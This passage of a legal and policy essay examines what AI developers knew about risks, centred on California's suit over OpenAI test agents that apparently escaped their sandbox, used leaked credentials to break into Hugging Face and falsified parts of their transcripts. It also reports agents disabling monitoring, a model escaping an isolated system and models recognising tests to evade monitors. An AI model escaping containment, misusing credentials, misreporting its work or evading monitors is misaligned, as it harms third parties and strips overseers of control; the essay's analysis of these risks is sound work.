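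Second, the state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. Ignoring a sign involves being aware of it, which is enough for recklessness if the risk was serious and unjustified, whereas missing one is at most careless. The decision of 27 June is the best evidence that OpenAI ignored a sign, because responders examined the activity and let the test run. The leaked tokens of May look more like signs that it missed. The state doesn't have to choose between the two yet, but to show recklessness it will need to prove who had seen what.

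Third, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", meaning that OpenAI could and should have expected it, whatever its staff actually thought. Bonta points out that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. There is also some evidence that a member of staff had thought about this particular danger. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, says that one of the topics they worked on at OpenAI was what happens when models can cheat their way through the infrastructure they use.

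OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. But the company already had records relevant to all three. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The trouble in May had also begun with agents whose tasks were impossible. But an unsolved task may still be solvable, and a test of the strongest hackers should include tasks that earlier models failed.

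Finally, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The gap is evidence about OpenAI's candour, but not in itself evidence that it could have foreseen the July attack. To prove that OpenAI misled the public, the state would need to know when the company learned of each incident and what it was telling the public by then. The two totals may also depend on what counts as losing control. The state says OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents.

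### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the incident. The company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement that also mentions notifying the organisations affected.

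These efforts are a good answer to the claim that OpenAI doesn't take the problem seriously now, but they don't show what it knew in early July. The argument about other labs may even help the state. If every major lab had identified the problem before the break-in, a court that followed *Borel* would presume that OpenAI, as an expert in its field, knew of it too. If the labs identified it only afterwards, the argument helps OpenAI more.

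The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's August report, its own alert came first, on 19 July, and Hugging Face supplied the connection to the break-in a day later. Either way, OpenAI had known since 5 July that agents had taken control of one of its servers. The case, which Bonta filed in San Francisco Superior Court, was less than three weeks old in early December, so the state still has to prove nearly all of this.

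### Why OpenAI did not have to report it under SB 53

The incident did not require a report under California's SB 53 because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. KQED added that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

That exclusion applies only to incidents in which a model deceives its developer, and only when the evaluation was designed to bring out the deception. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking. After Wijk and colleagues reported in August that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, the state could argue that the incident involved a model deceiving its developer. The argument is not strong, because the falsification was small in scale and a deception is reportable only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

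The European rules may have a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, while the model that carried out most of the breach was never for sale. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A regulator could ask OpenAI about that part of the incident.

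### What earlier incidents prove

Plaintiffs often use earlier incidents to show notice, meaning that a defendant had learned of a danger before the harm. Courts generally ask how similar the earlier incidents were, and the answer depends heavily on how each side describes them. OpenAI could argue that July's events were new because hundreds of agents had never before coordinated a break-in at another company. The state could respond that in May, as in July, agents with blocked tasks left their sandbox and used leaked credentials on someone else's system.

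The state's description seems better for judging what OpenAI should have done, because developers choose precautions at that level of detail. Cutting the agents off from the shared server would have prevented both the small incident and the large one, and it didn't require predicting that the target would be Hugging Face. As Choi argues, the exact manner of an injury doesn't matter if its general nature was foreseeable.

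A developer can be nearly certain that something will happen again without having any idea when. Suppose it has run 20 batches of hacking tests and agents escaped in three of them. The best estimate for the next batch is 15%, which is well short of a high probability. But if nothing changes, the chance of at least one escape in the next ten batches is

1 − 0.85¹⁰,

or about 80%, and over the next 30 it is above 99%. A developer that planned 30 more batches might meet the *Model Penal Code*'s test for knowing a result, practical certainty, even though it couldn't say which batch would end in an escape.

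With only three escapes to go on, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, and at 3% the chance of an escape in 30 batches is only about 60%. The developer may also have fixed the cause. If all three escapes were through the same hole and it is now closed, they are weak evidence about the next batch. If each was through a different hole, closing all three hasn't changed the agents' tendency to look for another.

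An incident can give a company notice, in the ordinary sense, only if somebody there knew about it. This limits what the 80 or more incidents in California's complaint can prove. Any that OpenAI's staff noticed before July would support the claim that the company knew what its agents were like. Those that happened before July but were found in a later search show only what it might have discovered, and those that happened after July can't show what it knew in July.

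According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That report doesn't show what the company knew in July. But if an agent disables a monitor in 2027 and harms someone, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that it hadn't considered the possibility.

Developers can also learn of a risk from another company's incident. In April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. According to KQED, the model did this and then went further, building a route to the wider internet. Because the researcher had asked for an escape, the episode was weaker evidence of what a model would do unasked. But any developer that heard about it knew that a sandbox might not contain such a capable model.

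### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A judge in the California case would read the alert of 27 June knowing that a break-in followed two weeks later. The responders read it alongside any other alerts they had that week, some of which may have looked equally serious and led to nothing.

Judging the responders fairly requires looking at all the alerts that resembled theirs. Suppose a company gets 200 such alerts a year and two of them precede a break-in. Each alert then has about a 1% chance of preceding a break-in, however obvious the danger looks afterwards. But 1% may still be enough to require action. If a break-in costs $10 million and stopping a test would prevent it, stopping the test after such an alert saves $100,000 on average. The team should therefore have stopped the test if doing so cost $50,000, but could reasonably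 have let it run if stopping cost $500,000.

OpenAI's language shows how hard it is to separate hindsight from fault. The company wrote in its technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". "Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should" comes close to conceding that a careful company would have responded. A plaintiff will quote the summary, and OpenAI can answer that it was judging its staff by what it had since learned, and that this is not the legal standard.

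Records written at the time are the best protection against hindsight. A note from 27 June that read "they can't get any further from here" would help OpenAI more than anything its witnesses might say in 2028, and a note that the agents would probably try again would hurt it just as much. Such records may still come out, because The Next Web reports that 15 states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed it.

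OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders to its most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This should make future cases easier to judge, because a court could ask whether responders followed the rule without having to decide how dangerous the alert would have seemed at the time.

### Warnings from staff

An employee's warning can show more about what a developer knew than a log can, because somebody has already read the evidence and drawn a conclusion from it. The warning may show less if that conclusion is wrong or too vague to act on.

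Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they pursued market share "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", and that Altman's conduct was "reckless and willful". In announcing the suit, the Attorney General also accused them of ignoring repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. At least eight states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on users. OpenAI replied to such suits in October that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it.

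Since Florida wants Altman to pay personally, it will probably have to show what he knew. The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but it doesn't automatically treat the chief executive as knowing it too. A warning that went no higher than a middle manager could therefore be evidence against OpenAI but not against Altman.

The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private lawsuit, alleges that leading safety researchers complained that OpenAI was putting "shiny products" ahead of its safety culture and procedures. It alleges that Altman answered that there was a lot more to do, then overruled the safety team and compressed months of GPT-4o testing into a week.

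A warning about safety culture describes the company rather than anything the model does. It may help prove that OpenAI made inadequate efforts, particularly if testing was really cut to a week. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI knew GPT-4o would endanger a user in a mental health crisis. To prove that knowledge, the plaintiff would want a tester's message reporting that the model had agreed with a delusional user, preferably with the transcript attached.

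The date of a warning matters too, because a warning that staff gave after a launch can't show what the company knew when it launched. The number of other warnings also matters, because in a company with thousands of employees, somebody will have predicted almost any disaster, and that person will seem to have known about it in advance. A court should give more weight to a warning from someone whose job was to look for the problem, who had evidence, and who told a person with the authority to act.

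Managers may have good reasons to overrule a warning. If they asked for a further test and it found nothing, they considered the risk and reduced it. If they never replied, the warning is still evidence that they knew of the risk, and they have nothing to show that they took it seriously.

### Knowing about a user and knowing about a model

In February 2026 a shooter killed people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province later joined others in suing OpenAI in a federal court in California. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation that OpenAI staff had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT messages as dangerous and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders rejected the recommendation.

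If this is true, OpenAI had actual knowledge of what the shooter had written, because employees had read it. It is less clear that OpenAI knew an attack was coming. One can reasonably call the police over a threat that has a 5% chance of being real, so the staff's recommendation to do so doesn't show that anyone thought an attack highly probable. It does suggest that staff saw a serious risk, and the leaders who rejected the recommendation must at least have heard about that risk. Whether those leaders were reckless would depend partly on their reasons and on how often similar messages had led to violence.

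This is knowledge about a user, and it would matter just as much if the shooter had written the same things in emails that the provider's staff had read. It doesn't show that anything was wrong with the model. A claim that OpenAI knew its model was dangerous needs other evidence, such as tests or earlier conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged people who talked about violence.

The difference matters for OpenAI's defence in another case. A woman has sued the company in a federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

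The first argument, about the user, may well be right if no employee read the conversations and nothing in them revealed a plan. But it doesn't fully answer an allegation that the model encouraged the shooter, because a company can know that its product is dangerous without knowing who will misuse it or be hurt. For example, a carmaker that knows its brakes fail can't defend itself by saying that it didn't know the driver.

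The second argument would help OpenAI even if it had known more. A company is liable for failing to act on what it knows only if the law required it to act, and courts have not settled what an AI company must do when a user seems dangerous. The Tumbler Ridge cases, in which staff allegedly did know, may therefore depend more on whether OpenAI had a duty to act than on what it knew.

Suppose a developer samples its chatbot's conversations and finds that the chatbot encourages the user in one of every 1,000 conversations about attacking someone. If the chatbot has 5,000 such conversations a month, it encourages about five of these users. The developer can't name any of them from the sample, so it has nothing to tell the police, but it knows enough about its model for a plaintiff to argue that it had to fix the problem.

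## Estimates of how likely harm is

A developer can estimate how often its chatbot encourages violence by sampling conversations and counting. It can't count harms that haven't happened yet, so it has to estimate their likelihood by combining partial evidence with judgment.

### How developers arrive at an estimate

The simplest method is to ask people who know the model. Suppose five staff members estimate the chance that a new agent will cause a serious break-in within a year, and their answers are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 60%. The middle estimate is 1%, and the average is about 13%. The developer could honestly report either figure, so a reader needs to know how it combined the answers. The reason for the 60% estimate also matters, since the person who gave it may have seen a transcript that the others hadn't.

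A threat model breaks the harm into steps. In the case of the stray password, the agent might get stuck on a task, find a password to an outside system, use it, escape the developer's monitoring, and damage something valuable. The developer estimates the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. Tests can provide figures for some steps, such as how often the agent uses a password it finds, but the developer may have little more than a guess for others, such as how much damage the agent would do.

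A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power used them long before AI developers did. The author states a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can see which has the least support. This works only if the author is willing to find problems. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the safety case for a British military aircraft that caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A developer whose models have never caused a catastrophe could easily make the same mistake.

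### How uncertainty compounds

Suppose the developer judges that each of five steps has a chance of between 10% and 30%. The lowest and highest totals are

0.1⁵ = 0.001% and 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%.

The highest is 243 times the lowest, although the two estimates for each step differ only by a factor of three.

The total reaches these extremes only if every step is at the same end of its range. If every value from 10% to 30% is equally likely at each step, and the errors are unrelated, then nine times out of ten the total falls between about 0.008% and 0.08%, which is still a tenfold range. In practice the errors are often related, because the same team makes all the estimates from the same tests.

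Multiplying probabilities can also give a badly wrong estimate when the steps share a common cause. If five safeguards each have a 20% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.032%. But there might be a 5% chance that the model can reliably hide what it is doing, with each safeguard failing 90% of the time if it can and about 16% of the time if it can't. Although each safeguard would still have a 20% chance of failing overall, the chance that all five fail would be about 3%, roughly 90 times higher.

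### How Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 a "low" rating in November 2026. Mowshowitz describes the rating as an update to an existing assessment, so most of the argument is in the August risk report. That report covers models as they stood on 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2", which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's reconstruction of the argument, describes eight pathways to catastrophe. In some, a model sabotages safety research or hides a flaw in code to help a later model. In others, it copies itself to outside computers or undermines decisions inside a government. For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is roughly

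chance that it exists × harm if nothing stops it × chance that safeguards fail.

Anthropic has already seen some misalignment, so for that kind the first factor is high. The low rating depends on the other two factors, because Anthropic thinks the misconduct it has seen does little harm and that it would probably stop anything catastrophic. For severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, Anthropic relies mostly on the first factor, which it rates very low. It is less sure that it could stop such a model, which it calls only "somewhat likely".

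The most important assumption is Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the tests and monitoring the company relies on. If the claim is true, finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but a misaligned model with strong covert capabilities might also show no sign of it.

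The case for the safeguards also depends on the assessment of the model's covert capabilities. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of these would happen where the company monitors, and that it would notice at least one and respond. If a monitor catches each attempt 30% of the time, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. But a model that could recognise the monitor and work around it might make all ten undetected. A mistake about covert capabilities would therefore undermine both the evidence that the model is well behaved and the evidence that Anthropic could stop it if it misbehaved.

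The assumption is somewhat harder to defend for Mythos 5.2, since awareness of being tested apparently affected its choices more often than those of the earlier models Anthropic compared. A model would need to recognise a test to defeat it, though recognising it isn't necessarily enough. Anthropic can also miss things when no model is hiding them, as it did in its first search for cybersecurity incidents. When it published the August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's July test, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets.

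Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, criticised an earlier form of this argument in Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview. It also thought the assessments weren't crucial yet, because models of that ability seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That may be right, but the people who prepared the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, made a similar assumption before one caught fire and crashed in 2006.

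Outside reviewers have checked parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

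Mowshowitz calls such ratings "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then has to decide by feel whether a model has crossed a line. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions. But a court could read every test result in the report and still not know exactly how the company got from them to a rating of "low".

### Words and numbers

Anthropic has rated this kind of risk several times. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the models on sale in summer 2025, and reports and system cards have followed for newer ones. The exact scope varies a little, but the overall ratings were:

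| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those on sale in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | "Very low" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "Low" |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | "Low" |

In April, Anthropic said the risk had risen but still rated it "very low". If a developer used "very low" for anything under 1% and "low" for 1% to 5%, a ninefold increase from 0.1% to 0.9% would not change the rating, but a small increase from 0.9% to 1.1% would.

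"Low" and "very low" are also easy to confuse. The executive summary of the Mythos 5 system card originally gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, but less than two months later it raised its actual rating for the same model to "low". A rating depends on the developer's evidence as well as the model, so a later increase doesn't prove that the earlier rating was dishonest or careless.

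People may agree on a phrase but mean different things by it. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, asked colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

A developer that puts the probability of harm at 1% commits itself to more than one that calls it "low". Outsiders can compare the 1% with the estimates in the company's internal messages, multiply it by the size of the harm, and eventually check a series of such estimates against what happened. They can do none of this with "low" unless the developer defines it. But a single figure can look far more exact than the evidence behind it. After a calculation like the five-step one, a developer would be more honest to report a range of 0.001%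 to 0.24% than "0.03%".

A developer can also claim more than it meant to. In one version of the April report, Anthropic wrote that it believed it had "an achievable path" to keeping risks low. That claim covered all future models, including any dangers in them that nobody had found yet. In another version, apparently later, Anthropic limited the claim to "significant improvement" on the kinds of failure it had already identified in Mythos Preview.

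Even a vague rating can mislead if the company has no proper basis for it. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about how they reached it. By that reasoning, a company that told investors its risk was low, without mentioning that its model recognised most of the relevant tests, could be liable even if everyone there believed the rating.

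### How accurate the estimates are

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they rate at 10% happen about one time in ten. Weather forecasters can measure their calibration because they make a forecast every day. An AI developer can't do this for catastrophes. Suppose it rates 20 models at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each, when the true chance is 1%. There is still an 82% chance that none of the 20 causes one, and the developer would look well calibrated.

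Researchers can at least check forecasts of more common outcomes, and some of these are very accurate. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final training score from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power. OpenAI could also predict the model's success on some coding problems, but wrote that other abilities remained hard to predict. A court or regulator wants to know how likely a model is to cause harm, which a training score doesn't directly measure.

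Forecasts of particular achievements have been worse. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events, gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that anyone was badly calibrated, since events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen. But a developer should be wary if its safety argument depends on AI not gaining some ability for three more years.

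A model's dispositions may be even harder to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. Before publishing, the team showed other AI safety researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. These outside researchers found the real results highly surprising.

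A developer that trained its model on flawed code in 2024 could therefore say, with good evidence, that experts wouldn't have expected the outcome. Developers can no longer say this about new training, because the result is now well known.

An estimate can also be wrong about the developer's own safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months and that the August risk report downgraded a verdict from February. No test of the model would have revealed that its filters were off. A developer has much less excuse for this kind of error than for a surprise like emergent misalignment, because it can check its own settings.

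### Whether a 1% estimate is knowledge

Suppose a developer believes there is a 1% chance that its agent will cause a particular harm next year, and the harm happens. The developer knew of a 1% risk, which may be enough for recklessness, but it didn't know the harm would happen, because 1% is far below practical certainty.

Whether a given chance of harm is enough to make a developer reckless depends largely on the size of the harm. Nobody would call a developer reckless for accepting a 1% chance that a customer's report is a day late. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people amounts to ten deaths on average, and a court could well find that risk substantial and unjustifiable. The benefits of releasing the agent also count, as does the cost of making it safer, which matters even more in a negligence case.

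A written estimate helps a developer if it shows that somebody considered the risk honestly, but earlier drafts can show that the estimate was not honest. If the safety team wrote 10% and a manager changed it to 1% without new evidence, a plaintiff would argue that the company knew of a 10% risk and chose to publish a more convenient number.

It is harder to say what a company knows when its staff disagree. If four employees put the probability of harm at 2% or less and a fifth puts it at 60%, the fifth may be aware of a high probability, but it doesn't follow that the company is, because a forecast isn't quite the same as a fact that an employee has learned at work. If the fifth employee based the estimate on a transcript of the agent breaking into another system, the company knows what was in the transcript, but if the estimate came from general pessimism, the company knows only that one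 of its employees is pessimistic.

### Executives who predict catastrophe

Pessimistic estimates sometimes come from the chief executives of AI companies. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) alleges that the companies give "terrifying and intolerably high odds" of extreme devastation.

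The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Elon Musk's remark that it could bring "civilization destruction". It cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also refers to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who, unlike the others, gave a number, saying in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".

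These statements are weak evidence of what a company knows about its own model. Altman made his before OpenAI opened in December 2015, so it can't show what OpenAI knew. Amodei's is about the future of AI in general, including other companies' models and what people and governments do with them. He could sincerely believe it and also believe that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. But a plaintiff could reasonably ask Anthropic to explain how the two estimates fit together.

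Amodei's 25% estimate is best treated as an opinion. Bommasani and colleagues point out that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm from AI, and nobody has a method for settling the question. But the estimate can still be evidence that he was aware of the risk. Someone who sincerely puts the probability of a catastrophe at 25% can't later claim never to have thought of it, and a chief executive's awareness ordinarily counts as the company's.

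Such statements may also be advocacy. An executive might give a high number to persuade governments to regulate the industry, and some chief executives have supported slowing AI development so that safety measures can catch up. Executives might also emphasize danger to make their products sound powerful. The more a statement was made for effect, the weaker it is as evidence of what the speaker believed. However, a company would find it awkward to argue in court that its chief executive didn't mean what they said.

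A share prospectus is a more deliberate statement, because a company is legally liable for misleading investors in it. According to the complaint, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. That admission covers how large the harm could be, but not how likely it is. Companies also list almost every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Law360 reported in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* that Anthropic's risk disclosures run to more than 90 pages.

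The plaintiffs make two narrower allegations that are easier to support. They allege that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions", and that the companies know of no reliable way to control them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests and incident reports are good evidence for the first allegation, at least for those two companies. For the second, the plaintiffs can point to Anthropic's warning to investors that its models may operate outside its controls. However, a company may think its methods are adequate for today's models without thinking they are reliable in general.

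The plaintiffs may not need to prove knowledge. California's Unfair Competition Law doesn't generally require it, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful regardless of what anyone believed, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The plaintiffs are more likely to have difficulty because the catastrophe hasn't happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt whether executives' warnings allow anyone to sue before a disaster happens. The nonprofits partly address this by claiming that they have already been injured, because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

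The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and Meta declined to comment to Reuters. None had filed a response in court by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny.

If the case gets far enough for the two sides to exchange documents, the executives' interviews will probably matter less than estimates the plaintiffs haven't seen. An internal memo with an estimated 2% chance that the next model would help someone carry out a biological attack, with the test results attached, would be much better evidence of what the company knew than a public guess of 25% about the future of AI.

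## Liability for what was unknown or never looked for

A plaintiff can find an internal memo about a danger only if someone at the company investigated the danger and wrote one. If companies are liable only for dangers they knew about, they can protect themselves by not running tests that might reveal a problem, since the results could lose them a lawsuit.

### Why ignorance can pay

The chemical industry had this problem long before AI developers did. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reported that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals on sale, and partly blamed the courts. Someone who sued over a cancer had to produce research showing that the chemical could cause it. The manufacturer was in the best position to do that research, but if it did none, usually nobody else did either, and the case failed. Wagner calls this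 "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that did test its product faced a "penalty for knowledge", because the results might give plaintiffs the evidence they lacked, and courts gave it no dependable protection for having tested well.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a developer's new agent has a fault that will cause a $1 billion loss. A $2 million test would find the fault 80% of the time, and fixing it would cost $20 million. If the developer is liable only for faults it knew about, skipping the test costs it nothing, while running it costs about $2.2 million on average ($2 million for the test, plus a 0.8% chance of having to pay for the fix). So the developer saves money by skipping the test, but leaves other people with an expected loss of $10 million. The doctrine of wilful blindness wouldn't make the developer liable, because it requires belief in a high probability that the fault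 exists, and a 1% chance is far below that.

Frontier developers test their models, and several have published embarrassing results. They need tests to improve their products and reassure customers, and a model's faults can show up within days, whereas a cancer caused by a product may take decades to appear. The incentive not to know is therefore more likely to affect smaller decisions, such as whether to follow up an odd result. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from weighing, disclosing or pursuing evidence of danger. This is especially worrying with AI because society relies heavily on developers to identify the risks.

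Wagner also distinguishes uncertainty that testing could resolve from uncertainty that it couldn't. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and keep another three million for comparison, which nobody does. A developer that wants to show its agent fails less than once in a million uses would also need millions of trials, though running an agent is easier than testing an animal. Wagner objects that the courts made victims bear the consequences of both kinds of uncertainty. That is much easier to defend when no affordable test would have helped than when the company simply didn't run one.

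### A duty to test

Wagner's later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), argues that liability rules should make companies disclose what they know and also investigate what they have deliberately left unknown. Negligence law can already do some of this. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat's owner for having no working radio receiver on board, although tugs commonly went without one. The court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost for lack of one.

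A court could make a similar comparison for the agent. Fixing the fault without first testing for it would cost $20 million and avoid an expected loss of $10 million, so doing nothing looks rational. But if the developer tests first and pays for the fix only when the test finds the fault, the expected total is

$2 million + (0.8% × $20 million) + (0.2% × $1 billion) ≈ $4.2 million.

The last term is the loss from faults that the test misses. Testing saves nearly $6 million on average compared with doing nothing, so a developer can't justify skipping the test on the grounds that the fix was too expensive.

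The result depends on how good the test is. If it finds a share d of such faults, the expected total in millions of dollars is

12 − 9.8d,

which is below $10 million only if d is more than about 20%. Suppose the fault is a bad disposition, and nine times out of ten the model recognises the test and behaves well. The test then finds 8% of faults instead of 80%, and the expected total rises to $11.2 million, which is worse than not testing at all. False alarms matter less here. If the test wrongly flagged 10% of sound models and the developer paid for an unnecessary fix each time, the total would still be only about $6.1 million.

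A duty to test should therefore require tests that have a decent chance of finding a fault if there is one. A court would need evidence of how often a test catches the fault in question, such as its results on models where that fault was planted.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is the best foundation for AI liability, mainly because it is flexible. Product liability applies only when a company sells or distributes a product, so it wouldn't cover an unreleased research model that escaped during an internal test, as one of OpenAI's did. Negligence would cover that case, and it also lets courts consider a model's benefits. If a chatbot suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, its developer is liable only if the company was careless, so developers remain willing to offer medical help.

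Plaintiffs still have to prove that the skipped test would probably have prevented the harm. They may be able to if the test finds 80% of such faults. If the best available test finds only 40%, it is still worth running, because it lowers the expected total from $10 million to $8.1 million, but a victim can't show that it would probably have found the fault. A developer that skips the test therefore saves its cost and pays no damages. The same problem arises with any test that finds between about 20% and 50% of faults, and would arise with an audit like the one in which an AI investigator, using ordinary chat, found planted behaviours in about 35% of runs.

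Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, expects such difficulties to defeat many negligence claims against AI developers. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the rules on causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. Applying this rule to skipped tests would sometimes make developers pay for harm that the tests wouldn't have prevented, which is harsh, though they could have avoided it by running the tests.

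Plaintiffs may also struggle to find an expert who can explain what a careful developer would have done, because many of the people who know have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", which would let a jury infer negligence solely from a model doing something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, such as breaking into another company's server. The developer could still defend itself by showing how carefully it had tested the model. This would give it a reason to keep good records and so offset some of the penalty for knowledge.

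Even so, some victims will never sue, and others will lose cases they should win. If victims of an untested fault recover their losses only one time in five, skipping the test costs the developer $2 million on average, slightly less than testing does. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer has not taken reasonable steps to discover a harmful incident, or has not hired independent investigators. In this example, doubling the damages would make testing cheaper than skipping it. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would fully remove the incentive not to know, and thinks the law must also require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

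Under negligence, victims bear the cost of what nobody could have known and of what a careful developer happened to miss. In the example, they are left with an expected loss of $2 million even though the developer ran the right test and would have fixed anything it found.

### Defects and the state of the art

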